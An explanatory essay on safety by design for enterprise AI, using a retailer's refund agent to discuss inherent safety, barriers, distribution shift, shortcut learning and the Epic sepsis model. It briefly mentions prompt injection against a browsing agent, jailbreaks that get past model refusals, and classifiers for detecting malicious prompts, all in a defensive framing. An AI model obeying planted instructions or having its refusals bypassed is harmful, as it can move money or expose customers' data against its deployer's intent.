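# Safety by design in enterprise AI systems, and how such systems handle unexpected situations

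## What does it mean to design an AI system for safety?

Safety by design means removing or limiting the ways a product can cause harm while specifying, building and testing it, rather than adding warnings or making repairs once people are using it. The idea comes from older fields of engineering, such as the design of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and bridges. Companies now apply the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI) systems they sell or run, such as software that scores loan applications, predicts demand, answers customers and, increasingly, acts without human involvement.

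A retailer might put a customer-service agent on its website to read customers' messages, look up their orders and issue refunds. An *agent* is an AI system that acts through software tools, such as the one that issues refunds here. This agent runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The *AI system* is the whole deployed product: the model, the data, the surrounding software, the tools, the permissions and the staff who oversee it. The *provider* is the organisation that builds and supplies the system, and the *deployer*, here the retailer, is the organisation that uses it in its own work. One company can be both.

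A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. If the agent has permission to send any sum to any bank account, the hazard exists even when nothing goes wrong. A *barrier* is a safeguard between a failure and the harm it could cause, such as a refund limit built into the payment software.

The *operating envelope* is the stated set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which someone has shown the system to be safe. *Robustness* is how well the system keeps performing when conditions differ from those its makers built and tested it for. If the retailer buys a furniture chain and customers start writing about half-delivered wardrobes, the system faces *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Shift that builds up over time after release is *drift*. An *out-of-distribution input* is a single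 input unlike anything in the training data, which might be a claim on an order paid for with three gift cards and a foreign debit card.

The agent may handle that message badly and still report high confidence. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches actual success, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act, which the system can do when its confidence is too low. It then uses a *fallback*, which means following a simpler rule, handing the task to a person, or stopping.

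Safety differs from accuracy, reliability and security. Accuracy measures how often the output is right, not how much harm the errors do. An agent that errs on 2% of refunds, always by sending a valid claim to a human for review, may be safer than one that errs on 0.5% by paying people who aren't owed a refund. Reliability is doing the specified job without failure. An agent that reliably applies a badly written refund policy can lose a lot of money, while one that crashes and leaves the queue to staff is unreliable but does little damage. Security is protection against deliberate attack. It overlaps with safety wherever a fraudster can talk the agent into a payment, but many accidents involve no attacker.

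Whether a mistaken refund is a safety matter depends on which losses count as harm. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) includes damage to property and the environment among the losses that safety engineers should prevent. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold. One wrong $20 refund falls below most people's threshold, but ten thousand of them might not. The agent can also read orders, so it could disclose a customer's home address to a violent former partner, which most people would consider severe enough to be a harm.

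### From chemical plants to four practices

In 1974 a vapour cloud exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. The explosion killed 28 people, according to NSPE, a society of American engineers. The plant turned only a little of its raw material into product on each pass, so it recycled the rest and held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. Engineers then usually dealt with such a stock by adding alarms, valves and procedures. Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, asked whether the plant needed so much liquid. He argued for keeping less in a 1977 lecture, published in 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

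Kletz's later paper, *Inherently Safer Plants*, set out the methods: use less of the dangerous material, use a safer one, use it in a milder form, or drop the dangerous operation. It also separated inherent safety from two weaker kinds, active and passive protection. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive because it works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. A material that cannot burn is inherently safer because it removes the fire hazard itself.

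For the refund agent, a prompt instruction never to pay more than the order's price resembles the water spray, since it helps only if the model follows it. A designer following Kletz would instead change the refund tool to accept only an order number and always refund the order's price to the card used for the purchase. The agent would then have no way to specify a payment to a stranger, whatever mistakes it makes.

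This approach has limits, which Kletz's successors have acknowledged. Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety specialist, pointed out in the chemical engineers' magazine CEP (2012) that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Some hazards cannot be removed because the product depends on them, as petrol must burn to be useful. Reducing one hazard can also increase another. Murphy and Ackroyd's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives the example of a solvent with a lower boiling point, which guards against runaway reactions but raises the fire risk. Likewise, the narrow refund tool can still refund the wrong order, and a customer whose card has expired now has to wait for a human.

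Kletz's idea became one item in a wider list. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looked for principles common to many fields of engineering, and Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, named four:

- inherently safe design, which excludes a hazard from the start;
- safety factors, such as building a bridge for twice its greatest expected load;
- negative feedback, by which a device shuts itself down when it fails or its operator loses control;
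- multiple independent barriers, so that if one fails the next is still intact.

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sorted 24 principles from the literature into slightly different groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. This second grouping drops the separate category for independent barriers and adds one for procedures such as audits and training. Varshney applied it to machine learning.

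Varshney's machine learning counterpart to inherently safe design is a model that people can read, or one that uses only features with a causal link to the outcome. Developers can then spot a quirk in the training data and remove it before it causes harm, though the model may lose some accuracy on familiar data. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) added in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that explaining an opaque model afterwards does not qualify, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. Large language models do not fit this approach well. Even for self-driving cars, *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) set inherently safe AI aside as far off and worked on the other strategies. For an agent, it is probably better to limit what the model's outputs can do than to try to make the model itself inherently safe. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category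 Error* gives the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" and so cannot do much harm, whatever goes on inside it.

**Safety factors.** Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average error on past examples. Varshney's alternative guards against the worst plausible case. Let θ stand for something the designer does not know, such as the mix of customers who will write in. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of model h under that mix, and R\*(θ) the loss of the best model for it. The designer then looks for the h that makes this quantity small:

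max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R\*(θ) ]

In an invented example, model A has a loss of 2 in ordinary weeks and 12 in the holiday season, and model B has losses of 4 and 6. The best achievable losses are 2 and 5. If 90% of the training data comes from ordinary weeks, A has the lower average loss, 3.0 against 4.2. But A's loss can exceed the best achievable by 7, and B's by at most 2, so a cautious designer picks B. The analogy with bridges is imperfect because, as Hansson notes, a bridge's safety factor also covers unknown failure mechanisms and errors in the design itself, whereas the formula protects only against the values of θ that someone thought to include.

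Hansson's examples of **negative feedback** are the safety valve on a boiler and the handle that stops a train when the driver falls asleep. Varshney's counterpart is the *reject option*, in which the model reports that it cannot give a reliable prediction and a person decides. Low confidence is a poor trigger in regions where the model saw few or no examples, so Varshney recommended sending rare combinations of features straight to a person. Human review takes time. A refund can wait a few days, but Varshney and Alemzadeh observed that a system working in milliseconds can only stop in some reasonable manner.

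**Independent barriers.** Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury them in deep rock, so that if the copper has an unforeseen fault, the clay barrier remains. The refund agent could have a similar barrier in the form of a spending limit in ordinary payment code, which works the same way whatever the model produces. A second language model that checks the first is a weaker choice. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) warn that two models with the same training data will probably share limitations. Conventional software has had a similar problem. In her MIT course notes, *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2006) reported that separately written versions of a program had many faults in common, and that neither evidence nor theory supports the claim that such duplication yields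 ultra-high reliability.

Leveson's notes also rank the options: eliminate the hazard if possible, then make it less likely, then control it, then limit the damage. Laws and standards prescribe a similar order.

### Risk, uncertainty and the lifeboats

Hansson's argument for keeping a barrier that calculations show to be unnecessary starts from a distinction in decision theory between risk and uncertainty. Under *risk*, people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as in roulette. Under *uncertainty*, they know the probabilities poorly or not at all, and may not even know the possible outcomes, as in Hansson's example of choosing between two dinner parties. Nearly all decisions outside casinos and textbooks fall under uncertainty. An engineer may have good data on how often a part fails but not know whether the figure holds in a new setting. People also react to designs in ways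 nobody can quantify. For example, some drivers drive faster when they have better brakes.

The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, and four of them could flood without danger. Its builders therefore thought it unsinkable and fitted lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a new ship with a much stronger case for leaving out lifeboats. A careful analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would do far more good elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result may be disastrous if it is.

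Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the same thought into arithmetic. A safety analysis gives the chance of harm on the assumption that the analysis is sound. The full chance has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

"Probing the Improbable" works through a case in which a safety analysis puts the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. The paper assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the published figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. The assumed flaw rate may even be too low. The paper cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

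Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can generally lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but when a figure is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Another objection is that no analysis could ever meet such a standard, because the next one may also be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt without eliminating it. Independent barriers are useful for much the same reason.

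They also limit the argument to very high stakes, and say that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not call for this treatment. So a retailer cannot use it to justify every conceivable check on a $30 refund. The argument is stronger when the same mistake can repeat. The same model handles every conversation, so a flaw that testing missed could cause thousands of wrong refunds before anyone looks at the accounts.

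A limit on what a system can do can protect against problems nobody foresaw. For example, a daily ceiling on total refunds holds whether the trouble began with a forged receipt, a misread currency or a bad software update, so its designer did not have to predict the cause. A filter for known scam phrases, by contrast, helps only against scams that somebody has already listed. The drawback of the ceiling is that honest customers will have to wait on a busy day.

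### What a company promises, and about what

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists reliability and safety among six principles: "AI systems should perform reliably and safely." Beneath it is the question of how a system might function well across different conditions and contexts, "including ones that it wasn't originally intended for". This aim is ambitious and accounts for Hansson's kind of uncertainty. But the principle doesn't specify which harms count, how often they may happen or who checks, so the same sentence could be applied to an agent that pays the wrong person every month and to one that never has. It also combines reliability and safety, although a system can have one without the other.

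The same page links to a more detailed company standard and to case studies. One case study covers Browse with Copilot, which lets an AI carry out tasks on the web. Microsoft's team identified the danger of prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the model treats as instructions. The team staged realistic attacks, added layers of protection and released the feature as a preview first. This is much closer to safety by design than a general principle is, because it starts from a particular hazard.

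Researchers also dispute whether a safety claim should describe the model or the system in use. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model alone. Their best example is phishing, the use of fraudulent email to steal passwords or money. A phishing email may look like an ordinary office message about a deadline, because the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse must sit outside the model, such as in email scanners. Leveson had already made the same point about engineering in general, in a book that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

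Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to deliberately misleading inputs. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong in any context, and that it therefore makes sense to train models to refuse them. O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best when applied to the model and others when applied to the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

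The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. McDermid and colleagues call work on general models "upstream" safety and the assessment of a product in its setting "downstream" safety. A humanoid robot that handles frail people in a care home needs limits on its force, while the most important control for the same robot in a factory may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach. The meaning of a test score also depends on the setting. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, have succeeded in tens of percent of trials, while traditional safety targets can allow at most one failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues say that this gap looks enormous, but that whether it is unacceptable depends on the use.

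The system view is the right one for a retailer deciding whether to switch on a refund agent, because the money moves through the system. O'Keefe's point still matters in practice, because the retailer usually cannot retrain the model, and a bad tendency in the model carries over into every product built on it. Upstream test results are best treated as evidence about a component, which the people assessing the product must then interpret. McDermid and colleagues propose roughly this and admit that the methods still need research.

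If safety depends so much on context, a sceptic can fairly complain that "safety by design" can mean anything. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, found no single concise definition of safety. Depending on the field, the word could mean that an aircraft avoids collisions or that a chatbot doesn't invent facts. A company that chooses its own definition can hardly fail to meet it. The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* develops the complaint by comparing a machine-learning model to a metal rod. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, temperature and length of time, and a rod that bends too far fails. The essay argues that checking a model's safety is meaningless without such limits, and that a model released without them is unsafe. A reader's comment beneath the essay objects that the rod is equally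 strong whether or not a standard exists. That is true, but without a rating the buyer has little basis for deciding whether to trust the rod.

The complaint is mostly answered once the retailer writes down a claim that could be proven false. For example, it could claim that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 will reveal one customer's address to another, provided that the orders are under $300, the customers are in the United States or Canada, the conversations are in English or French, and the system has only the order-lookup and refund tools. This claim specifies a hazard, the operating conditions and a failure rate that can be tested against evidence. Engineers call the full version a *safety case*, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.

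Their outline of such a case for AI also includes the claim that the system stays sufficiently safe outside its defined conditions, which many statements of purpose omit. For the retailer, this might be a rule that the agent passes any message in another language to a member of staff and takes no action involving money. This is a weaker requirement than working well in all conditions, and a tester can check it in an afternoon by writing to the agent in Portuguese.

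## Why do models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how far can training prevent it?

A rule that sends Portuguese messages to staff works because someone thought of Portuguese beforehand. Most changes in a model's inputs are harder to spot, and different changes need different repairs. To tell them apart, researchers treat each case as a pair: an input x, such as the details of an order, and the right answer y, such as whether the order is fraudulent. The *joint distribution* p(x, y) gives the probability of every such pair. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) splits it in two equivalent ways:

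p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x) = p(x | y) × p(y)

The main types of distribution shift differ in which of four probabilities change and which stay fixed. Here p(x) is how common each input is, p(y) is how common each answer is, p(y | x) is the chance of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the chance of an input given the answer.

- *Covariate shift* changes p(x) but leaves p(y | x) alone. A lender that trained its model on people who walked into branches launches an app and starts hearing from much younger applicants. Someone of a given age, income and debt is as likely to repay as before, but the model has seen few people like this.
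- *Label shift* changes p(y) but leaves p(x | y) alone. A manufacturer ships a bad batch of kettles, and complaints about faulty goods rise from 5% to 30% of a retailer's messages, in much the same words as before.
- *Concept shift* changes p(y | x). The retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60, so a request on day 45, which used to deserve a refusal, now deserves a refund.
- *Inputs of an entirely new kind* have no right answer among those the model learned. The retailer starts selling subscriptions, and its message classifier has no category for cancelling one.

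*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a new kind of input with a picture of a fox given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The paper counts this as a form of concept shift, but a business does better to distinguish it from a policy change. After a policy change, the retailer can relabel its old cases and retrain, but it has no old cases of a new kind of request.

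Real changes often mix these types of shift. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity, but fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Tasche (2026) writes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions because they are intuitive and easy to compute with. Critics object that many common tasks fit neither.

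### A fraud screen when fraud becomes rare

Label shift can make most of a fraud screen's flags wrong even if the model doesn't change. Suppose the screen catches 90% of fraudulent orders and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10% of 10,000 orders are fraudulent, it flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent orders and 450 of the 9,000 honest ones, so about 67% of its 1,350 flags are correct. Then card companies tighten their identity checks, and fraud falls to 1% of orders. The screen now flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent orders and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. Staff who cancel every flagged order are now mostly cancelling honest ones.

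A retailer that knows the new fraud rate can correct for it without retraining. The odds of fraud among all orders fell from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The odds that a flagged order is fraudulent fall by the same factor, from 2:1 to 2:11, which is the 15% again. Some algorithms can also estimate the new rate from incoming orders that nobody has checked.

But this correction is right only if the change is label shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In the fraud screen example, the retailer sees only that flags have dropped from 13.5% of orders to 5.85%. Fraud may have fallen to 1%, or the mix of customers may have changed while a flagged order is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In the second case, 67% of flags are still correct and about 5% of orders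 are fraudulent. Somebody has to investigate a sample of orders to find out which explanation is right.

### Shortcuts and accidental choices

A model that scored well can still fail when a shift makes its inputs unfamiliar. One explanation is *shortcut learning*, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as the common cause behind many of deep learning's problems. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data, and on test data collected in the same way, but isn't the rule the developers wanted.

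In a well-known example, a network trained to diagnose skin cancer from photographs came to rely heavily on ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so ink was a good sign of cancer, and training favours any feature that reduces errors. A test set taken from the same photographs would not expose the problem, because the ink is there too. In a clinic, the network is supposed to help diagnose lesions that no doctor has judged yet, and these have no ink around them.

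A model that relies on a shortcut does worst when the shortcut starts pointing to the wrong answer. To study this, researchers built Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits tinted so that the colour predicts the answer. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version with three sets of images. Colour is strongly correlated with the answer in two sets, and the correlation is equally strong but reversed in the third. Standard methods were accurate on the first two sets and did badly on the third. A refund model could fail in the same way if it learned from past decisions that claims with a photo of the damage are usually honest. Once fraudsters can produce convincing photos in seconds, a photo may become a sign of fraud.

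The other explanation is *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test score. Since these models can't be distinguished by their scores, which one the procedure returns is more or less accidental. It may depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

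Developers can see the difference by training twice. In the skin-cancer case, ink did predict the answer, so the highest-scoring model had to use it, and a second run would probably fail the same way. With underspecification, a sound model with an equally good score exists, and the second run might produce it or another bad one. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this in production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They retrained each system, changing only arbitrary details such as the seed, then ran stress tests on deliberately altered or selected inputs. Ordinary scores hardly changed, but stress-test results varied from run to run in every application they tested.

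This is a problem for companies that buy models, because a provider can retrain with the same code and data, report the same accuracy, and ship a product with different faults. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for each behaviour that matters. Their results also suggest that choosing a sounder model need not reduce accuracy on familiar data, since the candidate models were equally accurate on it.

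*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that if most questions on a benchmark are easy, two models can get nearly the same score even when one does much better on the hard questions a buyer cares about.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. One in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It used a form of logistic regression, which is much older and simpler than a neural network, so its later failures were not peculiar to deep learning.

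*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

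Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Alerts could have made the most difference for patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, but the model identified only 183 of them, 7% of all patients with sepsis. About 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

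Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said the two sides had defined sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. So part of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 came from evaluating the tool differently, and only part, if any, came from testing it on different patients.

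*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports on a later study of 77,000 adults that makes the model look much like the skin-cancer network. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a co-author of the study, suspects that some of the model's input data encoded doctors' suspicions. A model can score well by detecting that a doctor is already worried, but a warning at that point is of little use.

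Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

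Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different algorithm and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and the new version beat the old one at every site. When the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson cited this study in reply to the meta-analysis and noted that the meta-analysis had mostly covered first-generation models.

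The new version still produces many false alarms. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The cut-off score for that setting was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more patients than it expected.

How a sepsis prediction model is evaluated affects its measured performance about as much as which hospital it is tested in. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of such a model on 198,494 visits and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a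 blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. It did not fall when they used the first blood culture or antibiotic order as the cutoff instead.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score, well within the range of the tuned copies. It fell to 0.62 when every score was counted separately, which is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues' locally trained copy reached 0.84 when judged score by score. This suggests that local data helped, but the comparison is rough because the two teams calculated the figure differently and worked in different hospitals.

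### Broader data, altered data and several models

The most direct remedy is to collect more varied training data, so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. Tuning the sepsis model on data from a hospital's own patients is a narrow example. *Pretraining* applies the same idea more broadly. Developers first train a model on a very large general collection, such as text or images from the web, and then adapt it to the task.

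*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examined how training data affects the way CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images, handles unfamiliar images. The researchers controlled which image styles the training data included, and which classes of object appeared in each style. Training on more styles improved results on new ones. But adding some pictures in the test style did not always help the model recognise objects it had never seen in that style. It needed to have seen many other kinds of object in the style, and even then it did poorly on some styles. By analogy, an agent that has read English complaints about furniture and French complaints about shoes may still be weak on French complaints about furniture.

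Pretraining also makes it hard to know which inputs are unfamiliar. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that leaks often compromise tests of large pretrained models, because the supposedly new images may have been in the training data. Its remedy is to make CLIP "forget" some styles before testing it on them. A retailer whose agent runs on someone else's language model usually cannot do that, so its most reliable source of unseen examples is probably messages customers wrote after the model's training ended.

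When new data is expensive, developers can alter the data they already have, which is called *augmentation*. With photographs, they randomly crop, flip or recolour the image, or convert it to greyscale, and keep the label the same. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features. A network that sees each object in many colours learns not to use colour as a shortcut. The method works only if developers pick the right feature to remove, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz admit takes some luck. For refund messages, developers could add typing errors, change the currency or rephrase the request. They have to check that the right answer stays the same, since a small edit can turn "the parcel arrived" into "the parcel never arrived".

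An *ensemble* is a set of models whose outputs the system combines by majority vote or averaging. Developers typically train the same network several times with different seeds. If three fraud screens each get 10% of orders wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 for exactly two failing, plus 0.1³ for all three). Ensembles are therefore a natural response to underspecification, because models trained with different seeds can learn different shortcuts and partly cancel each other's mistakes. But if all three learned the same shortcut from the same data, they fail on the same orders and the majority is still wrong on 10%. Shared faults also weaken a second language model as a barrier.

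### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group of customers can do badly without much effect on the total. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group does worst. Let h be the model, ℓ the loss on a single case and E_g the average over the cases in group g. The method looks for the h that achieves

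min over h of max over g of E_g[ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

Developers divide the training data into groups, for example by language, product type or season, and give each group a weight. At each step of training, the program measures each group's average loss and increases the weights of those with high losses. One standard rule multiplies each weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. A large network can nearly memorize its training cases, after which every group's training loss is close to zero and the weights have little effect. Developers therefore also have to limit how closely the network fits the training data.

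The formula resembles Varshney's rule for safety factors, except that it compares losses without subtracting the best achievable loss. In that example, the first invented model has a loss of 2 in ordinary weeks and 12 in the holiday season, and the second has losses of 4 and 6. The second is also the better choice under this formula.

Group DRO offers something close to a guarantee. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it cannot exceed the highest group loss. If the second model's group losses are no higher on new cases, its average loss stays at 6 or below however long the holiday season lasts. But the guarantee covers only average loss. The fraud screen misses 10% of frauds and flags 5% of honest orders, so its overall error rate never exceeds 10% at any level of fraud, yet the share of its flags that were correct fell to 15%. The guarantee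 also doesn't cover groups missing from the list.

### How the methods compare with ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for coping with *domains* absent from training, where a domain is a source or style of data, such as one hospital or one camera. They had tested these methods under different conditions, so the results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, both at Facebook AI Research, built a common testbed called DomainBed, with seven image datasets and nine methods, including ordinary training and group DRO. They trained each network on all domains but one and tested it on the one left out. Counting repeats and different settings, they trained 45,900 networks.

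Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains, group DRO 65.5%, and the best method 67.2%. The researchers tried three ways of choosing each method's settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of them. Ordinary training also outperformed all previously published results, and the researchers attributed this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They said some of the special methods might improve with the same care, so they did not claim that these methods were useless. Group DRO's low score is not very surprising, because its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training domains, and a hidden domain is generally not such a mixture.

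The Colored MNIST results help explain the general disappointment. When the researchers chose the settings that did best on held-back images from the training domains, all nine methods scored about 52%, hardly better than guessing. When they instead left out each training domain in turn and chose the settings that did best on the omitted domains, scores fell to between 29% and 43%. When they chose settings by checking against the hidden domain, ordinary training reached 58.5%, while invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose link to the answer is the same in every training domain, reached 70.2%. Invariant risk minimisation could therefore help, but only developers who already had data from the new domain could find the right settings, and they could have trained on that data instead.

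DomainBed used image networks of its time. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticised the standard protocol for not addressing pretrained weights, which may leak information about the supposedly hidden domain. Such a leak could inflate the scores, but it is no particular reason to expect the special methods to outperform ordinary training.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a pattern that helps explain why ordinary training did so well. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, including new satellite images and new versions of standard photo collections, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once the axes were rescaled. On one new photo collection,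 the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models. When a model was trained for longer, or on more data of the same kind, its two accuracies changed together and it stayed on the line.

Where the pattern holds, a buyer can choose the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to be the best on the shifted data too, although all the models do worse there than their scores suggest. The pattern did not hold for models that look for tumours in tissue slides, which Miller and colleagues also tested, using slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Pretraining on general photographs did not make the results more predictable. Strong augmentation narrowed the spread considerably but did not remove it. A buyer cannot tell from the familiar score whether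 a product will behave like the satellite models or like the tumour models.

Newer work has found similar gaps in the small components that developers build on top of language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that a retailer might place in front of its agent to detect malicious prompts. One of them used the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Its AUC was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, but 0.912 when the researchers tested it on a dataset they had left out of training entirely. This means the chance of ranking a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The average understated the problem for the datasets that mattered most, because easy collections of harmless prompts showed almost no gap.

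*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) studied a signal inside four language models that indicates whether code is correct. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the signal's accuracy averaged 52% when it was fitted on data from that benchmark, 35% when fitted on another benchmark, and 22% when fitted on artificial examples. On HumanEval, an easier benchmark, the same changes in fitting data lowered accuracy only from 50% to 43% and 42%, respectively.

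Neither study shows that language models fail so badly on new wording. A large language model was trained on far more varied data than any network in DomainBed, and the CLIP results suggest that such variety helps. But a company's own additions, such as a filter or a confidence score, are often trained on a few thousand examples from one or two sources. The company can easily run the same test on these additions by leaving out an entire source, such as one country's customers or one year of complaints, and measuring how far performance drops.

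### Inputs nobody sampled

Theory gives a limited guarantee for shifted data. If D is the distribution of the training data and D′ the distribution in use, classical results for a model f have the form

| accuracy on D − accuracy on D′ | ≤ d(D, D′)

where d measures how different the two distributions are. One such measure runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no inputs in common. If d is 0.03, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data keeps at least 92%. If d is 1, the bound allows any accuracy at all. That is the situation for inputs of an entirely new kind, and no amount of extra data from D changes it.

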